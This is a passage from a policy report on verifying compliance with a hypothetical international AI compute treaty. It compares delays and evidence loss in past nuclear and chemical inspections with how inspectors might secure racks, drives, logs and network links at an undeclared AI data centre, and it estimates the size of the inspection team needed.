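The rest came out mainly because the government changed. The agency took samples at the three locations in 2024 and later confirmed finding uranium of human origin, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). President Assad fell at the end of 2024. In July 2026 the new authorities disclosed a secret store, and inspectors had to tear down walls to reach its contents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). The store held about 73 tonnes of uranium metal. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes of this, according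 to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026).

Excavation at Dair Alzour exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The agency had said 15 years earlier that the site was very likely a reactor, and could now confirm it. Syria's seven weeks of clearing did not hide the reactor permanently, but it helped keep the case formally open for almost 19 years, during which nobody outside the country could account for the fuel.

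### Four Iranian sites

Before 2025, the IAEA took samples at several places that Iran had altered in different ways, which allows a closer look at what cleaning can achieve.

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had made parts there for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but denied having tested any with uranium. The IAEA asked to visit and take samples. Iran showed inspectors part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but did not let them take samples until August. The agency reported that month that Iran had considerably modified the premises since March, which might affect the results. Inspectors still found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted to having tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

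The particles were weaker evidence about the highly enriched uranium, because a trace can show that material was present without showing who made it. Iran said the uranium had come into the country on second-hand parts, and in 2005 the IAEA judged that its evidence tended to support this for most of the contamination.

Iran let inspectors visit Lavizan-Shian, also in Tehran, in June 2004, the same month that public allegations about a military research centre there appeared. The quick access made little difference because satellite images showed that Iran had already razed the buildings, between August 2003 and the following spring, and removed soil. Iran attributed the demolition to a land dispute with the city. Soil and vegetation samples contained no sign of nuclear material, but the IAEA cautioned in November 2004 that it would have been very difficult to detect any after such work. Two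 years later, it found a few uranium particles, some of them highly enriched, on equipment connected with the centre that had left the site before the demolition.

The longest wait was at Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran. Inspectors had gone there twice in 2005 and seen nothing unusual in the buildings they chose. The agency later received information that Iran had installed a steel chamber for explosives tests in a different building. In early 2012 it asked to see that building, and Iran refused. Satellite images had shown almost no activity there for years, but within weeks of the request they showed crews at work. Over the following months Iran demolished nearby structures, scraped away earth and renovated the building.

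The IAEA's director general entered the suspect building at Parchin in September 2015, after a delay of about three and a half years, and found no explosives chamber. Iranian staff took samples while the agency monitored them, and the laboratory found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium. The agency considered this too little to establish a connection with nuclear material. In its final assessment that December, it said Iran's activities at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. It also rejected Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals, so neither account was established.

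Turquzabad most resembles the warehouse in the imagined AI accusation, since it too looked like an ordinary storage yard. Israel's prime minister named it publicly at the United Nations in September 2018, and the IAEA took samples early the next year. By then the containers at the site were gone. The agency later concluded that Iran had dismantled some on the spot and removed others intact. The inspectors still found processed uranium particles, and Iran never gave an explanation that the agency accepted as technically credible. However, inspectors could not determine from the particles where the intact containers had gone.

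### Iran since June 2025

That difficulty now applies to Iran's main stockpile. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not entered the damaged facilities since. Murphy reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material, the unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits that showed where it was.

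In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors were back at many of the facilities that the strikes had missed. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and by the autumn the only site open to inspectors was the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which they visited in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Also in September, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance.

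An enrichment plant near Isfahan has never been inspected, 17 months after Iran declared it. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. Shafaq News reported that a year later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it was operating.

Iran's ambassador told the IAEA's board on 19 November 2026 that blaming Iran for the interruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. In a letter that February, quoted by Newsday, Iran had called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the November meeting that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran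 of stonewalling, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says it cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material while Iran withholds cooperation.

Durable traces are of limited help here. Nobody doubts that the uranium existed, and swabbing an empty tunnel would not show where it is now or how much of it remains. Inspectors under an AI agreement could face the same difficulty with accelerators. They might prove that a building once held a thousand of them and still not know where they are now.

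### Chemical attacks in Syria

Inspectors reached two sites of chemical attacks in Syria much sooner, although fighting made even short journeys slow. Rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. A UN team was already in the capital to investigate earlier allegations. Syria agreed on 25 August to let the team visit, and it entered the first suburb the next day, after snipers shot at its lead vehicle.

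The five-day delay damaged the evidence about where fragments lay more than the chemical evidence. The UN team had only a few hours at each location, and it wrote in its September 2013 report that other people had walked over the sites and moved fragments before it arrived. Some people also brought other suspected munitions, which might have come from anywhere. The team still found sarin or its breakdown products in many environmental samples and evidence of exposure in most of the blood it tested, and it considered the evidence of a sarin attack clear and convincing.

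The same team never reached Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, the site of an attack in March 2013 that Syria itself had asked the UN to investigate. Syria and the UN had spent months disagreeing about how widely the team could investigate. In its final report that December, the team said it had credible information that chemical weapons had been used there, but it could not verify this independently without samples it had controlled from collection to laboratory.

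At Douma, another Damascus suburb, the attack took place on 7 April 2018, and OPCW inspectors first entered on 21 April. Syrian and Russian forces took the town in between. A UN advance party came under fire on 17 April, which postponed the visit further. Families had already buried the dead, so the inspectors could not examine any bodies. They found two gas cylinders and chlorine compounds in materials such as wood, but no trace of nerve agents. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

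The two-week delay also contributed to a dispute that lasted years. The American ambassador to the OPCW feared that Russia had tampered with the site. Russia denied this and claimed that rebels had staged the attack. Two former OPCW inspectors later challenged the organisation's findings, and the OPCW rejected their criticism. In 2023 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force. An earlier visit might not have persuaded the governments involved, but it would have left less time for anyone to move a cylinder.

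### How loss relates to delay

| Case | Suspicion or request | Entry | Interval | Removed or altered | Still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib, Iraq | June 1991 | June 1991 | 3 days | All the equipment | Nothing |
| Fallujah, Iraq | June 1991 | Refused at the gate | Less than a day | Convoy leaving | Photographs of the equipment |
| Baghdad offices, Iraq | September 1991 | September 1991 | No warning; 4-day stand-off afterwards | Some documents confiscated | Bomb-design report, payrolls |
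| Dair Alzour, Syria | Bombed September 2007; IAEA informed April 2008 | June 2008 | 9½ months after the bombing | Building demolished and buried, pipes rerouted | Uranium, graphite and steel particles |
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | February 2003 | March 2003; samples in August | 6 months to sampling | Premises modified | Enriched uranium particles |
| Lavizan-Shian, Iran | June 2004 | June 2004 | Weeks | Buildings razed before the request | Nothing on site; particles on equipment elsewhere |
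| Parchin, Iran | Early 2012 | September 2015 | About 3½ years | Soil and structures removed, building renovated | Two uranium particles |
| Turquzabad, Iran | September 2018 | Early 2019 | About 5 months | Containers removed | Uranium particles |
| Bombed sites, Iran | June 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | Over 17 months | Unknown | Not yet known |
| Ghouta, Syria | 21 August 2013 | 26 August 2013 | 5 days | Fragments moved | Sarin and its breakdown products |
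| Douma, Syria | 7 April 2018 | 21 April 2018 | 14 days | Bodies buried | Chlorine compounds, two cylinders |

The length of a delay does not reliably predict how much evidence will be lost. Iraq emptied Abu Ghraib in three days, whereas uranium particles remained in the ground at Dair Alzour after Syria had had nine months to remove them. Inspectors reached Lavizan-Shian within weeks of the allegations, but Iran had demolished it months earlier, before they asked to visit. It seems more useful to compare how long the accused state has suspected that inspectors are coming with how long the particular evidence takes to remove. Moving magnets that weigh tonnes requires a convoy, and microscopic particles may be impossible to remove completely. Documents can quickly be burned or carried away, and most of what an AI inspector would want to read is closer to a document in this respect.

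### Why particles and breakdown products last

Uranium remains detectable because it decays very slowly and the IAEA can analyse tiny amounts. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the proportions of uranium isotopes in single particles from the cloth to distinguish natural from enriched uranium. A grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, only about 80 of those atoms will decay in 20 years. Handling uranium spreads such grains into cracks, ducts and soil, where a cleaning crew cannot see them.

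Cleaning can still remove so many grains that the result means little, as may have happened at Parchin. The grains also reveal little about scale. Those found at Dair Alzour pointed to nuclear work but did not indicate that Syria was hiding 73 tonnes of metal.

Sarin breaks down within days in damp conditions into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which then breaks down much more slowly into methylphosphonic acid. Both compounds contain a carbon-phosphorus bond that is hard to break and rare in nature, so finding them is strong evidence of a nerve agent. In 1994, Robin Black and colleagues at Porton Down, a British government laboratory, reported finding breakdown products of sarin and mustard gas in samples of soil and metal fragments from Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq. Investigators had collected the samples nearly four years after aircraft attacked the village in August 1988.

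Chlorine leaves much weaker evidence. It mostly ends up as chloride, which is also in table salt, so the OPCW's chemists at Douma had to look for less common compounds that form when chlorine reacts with materials such as wood. Even among chemical weapons, then, a two-week delay that is tolerable for one substance can be serious for another.

Large-scale removal is visible from satellites and aircraft. Inspectors had images of the excavated discs in Iraq, the buried reactor in Syria and the earthworks at Parchin. Such images prove that somebody changed the site, and the timing of the change may be suspicious, but they cannot show what was inside a building or a covered truck. An innocent state might have an ordinary reason to demolish a building. At an AI site, satellite images might show a truck collecting servers, but they would not show a technician erasing the disks and leaving the racks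 in place.

### The cases nobody knows about

The table is also a biased sample. Cases usually enter the public record because a spy, a defector, a satellite image or a detected particle revealed something. When concealment worked, there was no dispute to record, so the known cases probably make late inspections look more effective than they are.

The bias could be large. Suppose inspectors arrive late at ten guilty sites, five that handled uranium and five that only ran calculations on computers. If every uranium site leaves particles and no computing site leaves anything, the inspectors will confirm five violations and report five unproven suspicions. Someone who counts only the confirmed violations would conclude that late inspections always work, when they worked at half the sites overall and at none of the computing sites.

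Inspectors could easily have learned less in two of the cases above. If Assad had stayed in power, the fuel in Syria might still be behind its walls. If Iraq had not handed over the missing progress report, the inspectors' account of its bomb programme would have had a gap of unknown size. The sample is also skewed towards governments that obstructed inspectors. A state that admitted them promptly and had nothing to hide would rarely become a famous case, so we cannot tell from these cases how often suspicion is mistaken or delay is harmless.

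## What can be lost at an AI site and how it can be secured

Inspectors at an AI site would mostly be looking for the kind of evidence that disappeared first in Iraq and Iran. At the warehouse in the imagined accusation, a technician could delete the files without leaving a desk and a crew could load the machines onto a lorry, but removing the power and cooling equipment would take weeks. How much delay an agreement can allow depends on whether inspectors need the files, the machines, or the power and cooling equipment.

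### What disappears first

Computer investigators already try to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Brezinski and Killalea's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002), which the internet's main standards body published as best practice, lists a computer's memory first, then its disks, and the layout of the network and archived copies last. The table applies the same idea to an AI site. Its times are rough estimates.

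| Evidence | What removes it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data in memory | A power cut, or the next job | Seconds to minutes |
| Logs and checkpoints | Deletion, deliberate or routine | Minutes |
| Storage drives | Someone carrying them out | Minutes for one, hours for all those at the small example site |
| Accelerators and racks | A removal crew with lorries | Less than a day at the small example site, one to several weeks at the large one |
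| Power, cooling and the building | Dismantling or demolition | Weeks to months |

The accelerators' memory holds the model's current weights and the intermediate results of the computation, which are the most direct evidence of a run in progress. Switching off the machines would stop the violation but also destroy this evidence. Inspectors would do better to make the operator pause the run, save a checkpoint and leave the power on.

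Logs and checkpoints survive a power cut, but they are easy to delete, and operators often delete them for innocent reasons. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and the checkpoints needed to resume training are several times larger. Developers who save one every few hours soon have to discard the old ones. Many systems also erase old logs automatically. A missing file is therefore weak evidence of guilt unless the operator was under an order to keep it.

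Some of this material exists in more than one place. According to NVIDIA's user guide for its 72-accelerator rack (NVIDIA, 2025), the main checkpoints typically go to a large shared storage system outside the racks. Each rack also has 18 processor trays, each with four 3.84-terabyte data drives and a smaller drive that starts the operating system. The data drives can hold temporary checkpoints and, if the operator has set them up to, copies of training data. Inspectors should therefore secure the racks' own drives as well as the shared storage. They should keep the four data drives from each tray together, because the drives work as a single volume.

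The 14 racks at the small example site contain 1,260 drives, not counting the shared storage. Each data drive could hold 19 copies of the finished weights of the 100-billion-weight model.

### How long it would take to clear a site

The racks are heavy. TechRadar reports that one of NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks weighs 1.36 tonnes, so the racks would total 19 tonnes at the small example site and about 1,890 tonnes at the large one. Older equipment would weigh about the same. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts an eight-accelerator server of the previous generation at 130 kg, so servers holding 1,000 accelerators would weigh 16 tonnes without their cabinets.

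Twitter's move out of a Sacramento data centre is a rare example of how fast server racks can be removed when the owner accepts the risk of disruption. Elon Musk decided to empty the site in December 2022. Two senior employees had told him that moving the servers would take up to nine months, according to a Chronicles review of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. His team moved more than 700 racks in three days, using every truck available in the city, according to Business Insider's account of the same book. The rushed move left the servers unstable for two months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake.

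That is about 233 racks a day. Those racks held ordinary servers, though Isaacson gives their weight as about 2,500 pounds each, only a sixth less than NVIDIA's. AI racks would probably take longer to move because many have dense cabling between them and liquid cooling that a crew would have to drain. Their owner would also want the chips to work again. The large example site's chips cost about $3 billion, and a state that wrecked them while hiding them would itself have achieved much of what the agreement is meant to achieve.

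Installation times offer a slower comparison. NVIDIA (2024) announced that xAI's Colossus, a site in Memphis with 100,000 accelerators, took 122 days to build and began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training could have begun on only part of the machine, but NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the entire machine was set up in 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. If Huang is right, and each rack holds 64 accelerators, as Data Center Frontier reports, workers installed about 82 racks a day.

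| | Large example site | Small example site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,389 | 14 |
| Weight of racks | about 1,890 tonnes | about 19 tonnes |
| Loads for a 20-tonne lorry | 95 | 1 |
| Clearing time at 233 racks a day (Twitter) | 6 days | 1½ hours |
| Clearing time at 82 racks a day (Colossus) | 17 days | 4 hours |
| Clearing time at one rack an hour | 58 days | 14 hours |

The two faster rates come from large workforces, and a crew of that size would be too crowded to work efficiently in a room with 14 racks. One rack an hour seems more realistic for the small site. At that rate, a crew could clear it in 14 hours, well within the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows and far less than the 120 hours that the chemical treaty allows. Under either timetable, a crew would have time to empty the small site unless somebody watches the gate.

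At the large site, by contrast, a crew could remove 84% of the racks in 120 hours at the Twitter rate, or 30% at the Colossus rate. In 24 hours, it could remove 17% or 6%. Inspectors who arrived after a day would almost certainly find most of the racks, and those who arrived after five days would find either a good part of them or signs of a very hurried departure. Nearly 80 lorry loads in five days would be difficult to hide from anyone watching the roads.

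The draft by Scher and colleagues would also make it risky to remove chips from declared sites, because inspectors would know what should be there. States would give the agreement's technical body a register of their chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. A state would need to give 14 days' notice and obtain approval before moving any chips, and could not destroy any without supervision. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. If inspectors found an empty rack, the missing chips would be evidence of a violation, whatever they had been computing. These rules would help much less at a secret warehouse, because its chips would not be on the register.

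### What the site could compute in the meantime

Delay also lets the violation continue. At 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the large example site would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 120 hours (432,000 seconds). That is 17 times the draft's limit for a new training run, and more than four times the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Limiting the delay to 24 hours would reduce the total to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the draft's limit.

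The small site would perform a hundredth as much computation, which matters mainly if it is close to finishing a long run or is training an old model further. The loss is negligible for a set of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a set needs 7.3 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins, so it could not reach that threshold in five days.

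A cheating state would have to choose between computing and moving the machines, because machines in transit cannot train a model. But it could continue a training run for most of the waiting period and still delete its records before inspectors entered, because deletion takes so little time. A faster inspection reduces the extra computation roughly in proportion, but it does little to preserve the records unless it comes as a complete surprise.

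The simplest way to limit the computation is to order a pause when the notice arrives. Inspectors could check the pause from outside if they had reliable electricity readings, because accelerators draw much less power when idle. NVIDIA says its rack uses about 120 kilowatts, so at full load the small site's racks would use about 1.7 megawatts and the large site's about 167 megawatts, excluding cooling. A meter could show that consumption had fallen, but not whether the operator had paused the run or taken the racks away, so a pause order would also require someone watching the exits.

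### Who may search what leaves

The chemical treaty has detailed rules for exit monitoring, but the monitoring starts late. The following timetable for an undeclared site is based on the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. It assumes the shortest notice the treaty allows and the maximum time for every other step.

| Hours after notice | What has happened by then |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspected state learns the location |
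| 12 | The team lands |
| 24 | The inspected state starts to log vehicles leaving |
| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts its own monitoring |
| 120 | The team gets access |

Vehicles can therefore leave for 24 hours without anyone recording them, and for longer if the Director-General gives more than the minimum notice. During the next 24 hours, the accused state can log the traffic itself, using traffic lists, photographs or video, or let some of the inspectors do it. On the timetable above, a crew removing one rack an hour would have emptied the small example site ten hours before the log began.

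Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can identify the exits, film the traffic and go under escort to any part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may inspect vehicles that leave, subject to managed access. If the inspected state restricts a search, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the accusation.

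The rules exempt departing people and personal passenger cars from search. For chemical weapons, the negotiators could spare thousands of innocent employees a search without giving up much evidence. A 155 mm artillery shell weighs about 45 kg, so nobody could carry a stockpile out on foot, and moving a reactor vessel takes a lorry. Anyone who did smuggle out a few shells would probably leave traces of the agent behind.

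A storage drive fits in a pocket, and a private car could carry hundreds. The drive that starts the operating system in each of NVIDIA's trays is about the size of a stick of chewing gum, and its 1.92 terabytes could hold nine copies of the finished weights of the 100-billion-weight model. If someone removed a drive holding the only surviving copy of a checkpoint or log, the inspectors could lose their best evidence of a training run, and under the chemical rules they would have no right to stop the person carrying it.

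The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this gap. As soon as the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the site may be placed under surveillance, and officials from a party to the agreement may search any people or vehicles that leave. But the draft does not specify which party's officials would conduct the searches. If the inspected state could use its own, the rule would provide little assurance. Officials from the requesting state could start promptly only if they were already in the country.

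Searches would also have practical limits. Airport-style screening could find drives, but guards could not tell a drive holding a checkpoint from one holding family photographs without reading it, and many drives would be encrypted. A sensible rule might be to keep any drive in a sealed bag until both states agreed how to examine it. Employees' phones would be harder to handle because they have plenty of storage and people object strongly to losing them. This might affect a few dozen people at the small site, which is manageable, but it would affect hundreds of workers at every shift change at the large one.

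### Watching from outside

Satellites can photograph a site without permission and before anyone makes an accusation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary daylight images reveal at large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. The images clearly showed substations, cooling towers and generators. At a site near Ajman, in the Emirates, they showed that the foundations were still unfinished in April 2025, the month the owner announced that the steel structures were complete.

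xAI's Colossus site in Memphis shows how difficult it is to remove large equipment unnoticed. The company had received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, it began removing some, and anyone with the images could see the reduction by comparing those photographs with a satellite image from October, which showed 12.

Satellites are much less useful for monitoring what happens indoors. Daylight images cannot show racks or chips, and according to the Federation of American Scientists they are poorly suited to monitoring a site once it is running, because little changes outside except the parked cars. An estimate of Colossus's power from its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and satellite images cannot show how fast the fans are turning. Thermal images might do better. A commercial satellite launched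 in March 2026 can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the federation lists its use on data centres as future research.

Size makes a big difference here too. The study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which would include the large example site. The small one uses about 2% to 3% of that and could sit in an ordinary industrial building. A satellite could still help there by photographing the loading bay at the right moment, but clouds, darkness and the gaps between passes make this a matter of luck. Electricity records would be more reliable if the company keeping them were independent of the accused government.

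### Ordering the operator to keep its data

An agreement could forbid deleting files through a preservation order, although nothing outside the building can stop a technician from doing it. The order would take effect when the inspected state received notice, and would require the operator to suspend automatic deletion, keep every log, checkpoint and backup, and leave the drives where they are. Courts already issue such orders in lawsuits. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected but complied until the obligation ended in September, which suggests that a company can keep such data at short notice if it is worried about court penalties.

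Staff who know about an inspection may delete evidence, as happened in a European competition investigation. The European Commission searches the offices of companies it suspects of breaking competition law, usually without warning, and can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstruction. In March 2023 its officials visited the American company International Flavors and Fragrances (IFF) during an investigation into the perfume industry. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. Officials discovered the deletion when they examined the employee's phone. In June 2024 the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, having halved the penalty because the company cooperated.

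The employee deleted the messages while inspectors were already on the premises. An AI operator under the chemical timetable would have days to delete evidence. The officials could also seek copies of the messages from their recipients. AI inspectors would usually lack this advantage, because there may be no copy of a training run outside the organisation that performed it.

A fine of €15.9 million, about half the price of the small example site's chips, is also small compared with what an AI violation might be worth. A government that ordered the violation would not fine its own laboratory for obeying. Preservation orders therefore seem most useful where a company has cheated without its government's knowledge, or where some staff are reluctant to commit a second offence. Against a determined state, they would mainly make deleting files a violation in itself, which inspectors could report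 without proving what the files contained.

### Seals, cameras and cables

The European Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 for breaking a seal during an inspection. In May 2006 officials searching a subsidiary in Munich had locked documents in a room overnight and sealed the door. In the morning the seal showed signs of tampering. E.ON suggested several innocent causes, including vibration and a cleaning product, but the Commission rejected them, and the EU's courts upheld the fine. The Commission did not need to prove that anyone had opened the door or taken a document, because breaking the seal was an offence in itself.

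Inspectors could seal racks, drives and storage rooms and point cameras at them. At a declared site they could do this years before any accusation, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. At an undeclared site they could not seal a rack until they were inside, which under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules could be 120 hours after notice of the inspection. Until then they would have to stay outside the perimeter, where their cameras could cover only the exits.

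A seal on a rack also protects the hardware better than the data, because the machine behind it is still connected to a network and someone could delete its files remotely without breaking the seal. Competition officials met a similar problem when they searched the Czech company Energetický a průmyslový holding in 2009. They had the email accounts of several key people blocked, but later discovered that someone had changed the password of one account so that its owner could use it again, and that an employee had asked the IT department to divert incoming messages from others. The European Commission fined the company and a subsidiary €2.5 million.

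An AI site has more network links to control than an office. NVIDIA's guide describes seven separate networks for its racks, including one for storage, one for managing the equipment and one that can connect the site to the internet. A perimeter fence would not affect any of them. The 200 gigabytes of finished weights could leave over an ordinary commercial link of 10 gigabits per second in less than three minutes. The exit rules in the chemical treaty and the MIRI draft's inspection article cover vehicles, and the draft's also cover people, but neither set of rules covers data leaving by cable.

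One answer is to limit how fast data can leave. Anthropic announced in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it had begun to do this where it keeps its models, because the weights are so large that a slow connection makes them hard to steal. The same idea could serve an inspection. To keep 200 gigabytes from leaving within 120 hours, the limit would have to be below

200 × 10^9 × 8 ÷ 432,000 = 3.7 million bits per second

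For a 24-hour wait, the limit could be five times higher. Either limit would be slower than many home internet connections, but a site serving a chatbot could still send a lot of text, since a 500-word answer is only about three kilobytes. Training logs are often much smaller than weights, so they could still leave the site.

However, inspectors lose evidence when somebody deletes it, not when a copy leaves the site. A delete command is only a few bytes long and may come from outside, so a speed limit on outgoing data would not stop it. The operator would also have to block remote access to the storage and management networks, or disconnect the site altogether. Disconnection would protect the evidence best, but it could be expensive for an innocent operator whose servers run a hospital's software or a bank's chatbot. The chemical rules require that exit monitoring not unreasonably hamper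 a facility's normal operation. An AI agreement that allowed inspectors to disconnect a site would need stricter terms, perhaps including compensation if the accusation proved false.

Equipment installed in advance could avoid much of this difficulty. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure the chips' power use, and server enclosures that reveal tampering. Some of these could be added to existing machines. A record made before the accusation and stored where the operator cannot alter it would not depend on a preservation order. But much of this equipment is still in development, and operators would install it only at data centres that the inspectors already knew about.

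For an undeclared site, the best improvement is probably to separate the deadline for securing it from the deadline for entering it. The duty to pause runs, keep files and restrict network links could begin with the notice. Officials from the requesting state who already lived in the country could reach the gates within hours and record what left, before the inspection team set out. This would remove the 24 hours without a log and make it much harder to drive away 14 racks, but nobody outside could check whether the files were still there. A government that denies having computers in the warehouse also cannot easily confirm that it has stopped deleting files from them without contradicting itself, so the order would have to cover any computer at the address, whether or not the government admitted it existed.

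## How many inspectors are needed and with what skills

Inspectors would have to watch the gates day and night, which at a large data centre could alone take more people than the missile treaties allowed for a whole visit. These inspectors would need to know little about AI, but the smaller group examining racks and files would need to be experts. Many such experts come from the United States or China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other.

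### Team sizes in existing agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not fix the number of inspectors for a challenge inspection. Under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Director-General sets the size of the team to suit the case and must keep it to the minimum the task requires. The inspectors must come from a list for challenge inspections, and everyone on that list already does routine inspections.

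The CTBT, which has not yet taken effect, follows the same principle but allows at most 40 team members in the country at any time, except during drilling for radioactive samples (CTBTO, 2023). The team might have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres, but it would have 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

| Agreement | Largest team | Who the inspectors are |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No fixed number | OPCW inspectors, but no nationals of the requesting or inspected state |
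| CTBT | 40 | People nominated by states or by the organisation, with the same bar on nationals |
| INF Treaty, short-notice visit | 10 | The other party's inspectors |
| INF Treaty, residents at a missile factory | 30 | The other party's inspectors |
| New START | 10 | The other party's inspectors |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | No fixed number | IAEA inspectors whom the state has accepted |

Ten people could inspect a missile base because they compared what they saw with a list the other party supplied. Inspectors at a secret AI site would have no such list, and they would have to search files as well as count objects. The resident inspectors under the INF Treaty, who watched a single factory around the clock, are a better guide to what exit monitoring requires.

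### The 2002 exercise

In 2002, governments had only rehearsals of challenge inspections to learn from. Brazil, India, Britain, the United States and several other countries had held them, with teams of about ten. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop in Washington that May, where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional case involving a much bigger site.

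The site was a 700-acre (about 280-hectare) chemical complex with around 50 buildings, four gates and 600 workers. The scenario called for 30 inspectors. No charter or military aircraft was available, and the two airlines flying to the country had room for only ten inspectors per flight, so the team travelled on four flights over two days.

Four people landed first. The accused government refused to let them leave for the site until their colleagues had arrived and officials had examined the equipment, and the treaty gave them no right to insist. They waited 28 hours and then travelled five hours by road, reaching the site three hours before the treaty's 36-hour limit.

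The experts recommended an advance party of one person per entrance plus one more, which would have meant five people here. But a fifth person would not have helped, because the other four had to wait. An AI agreement would also need to give the advance party the right to go straight to the gates.

At the site, the team would set up a command centre, with someone always at a secure satellite telephone. The leader would divide the inspectors into small groups. Three or four groups would watch the gates and important buildings, two would interview staff, and others would audit records or take samples. A note-taker would accompany the leader and each group that dealt with the inspected state, because the team would later have to show how it had reached its findings. Each inspector would spend eight hours a day on active inspection, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting.

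The equipment weighed six tonnes. The inspected state could take four to six hours to check it, and the chemists would then need about as long to set up their laboratory. AI inspectors would not need a chemical laboratory, but they might need a similar amount of time to set up and test their forensic computers. British officials who had run rehearsals warned inspectors not to let the equipment dominate the mission.

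Some of the weaknesses Tucker records would be much more serious at an AI site. The OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, the recovery and examination of data from computers, so its inspectors could search a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed. It also had few interpreters who knew technical vocabulary. At a rehearsal in Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and those who spoke Spanish understood about 75% of what they heard. The OPCW could not hire outsiders at the last minute, because every team member first had to pass a lengthy approval process. It may have improved since 2002, but an AI inspectorate would need forensic examiners and interpreters on its approved list from the start.

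### A team for the large example site

Suppose that the large example site has four exits and that two people watch each of them in eight-hour shifts. The gates then need

4 exits × 2 people × 3 shifts = 24 people

Inside, inspectors would check a random sample of 59 of the 1,389 racks, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one irregular rack if 5% of them are irregular. If two people need an hour for each rack, the work comes to

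59 racks × 1 hour × 2 people = 118 person-hours

In the 84 hours (three and a half days) of a chemical inspection, a pair of inspectors working eight hours a day could check 28 racks, at one rack an hour. Two pairs could check only 56, so checking all 59 racks in the sample would take three pairs, or six people.

Watching the gates takes more people than the work on the racks because somebody must be there all night, and it also lasts longer. On the chemical weapons timetable, the team could spend 72 hours at the perimeter before the 84-hour inspection. Keeping eight people on duty for all 156 hours takes 1,248 person-hours, more than ten times the work on the racks. The table shows how the two numbers change with the assumptions.

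| Assumption | Gate watchers | Rack checkers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 6 |
| Only one gate stays open | 6 | 6 |
| 12-hour shifts at the gates | 16 | 6 |
| Four people at each exit, to search staff as well as vehicles | 48 | 6 |
| Three hours for each rack | 24 | 14 |
| All 59 racks within the first 24 hours | 24 | 16 |
| All 1,389 racks | 24 | 100 |

Closing gates would do the most to reduce the number of inspectors needed, but an offer to close them may hinder the inspection. In the 2002 scenario, the accused government told all the workers to stay at home, explaining that it could then seal every gate but one and free inspectors for other tasks. The inspectors had to wait outside several buildings while someone looked for the keys, and only the manager remained to answer questions. At a data centre, the same arrangement would send home the technicians who know where the logs are.

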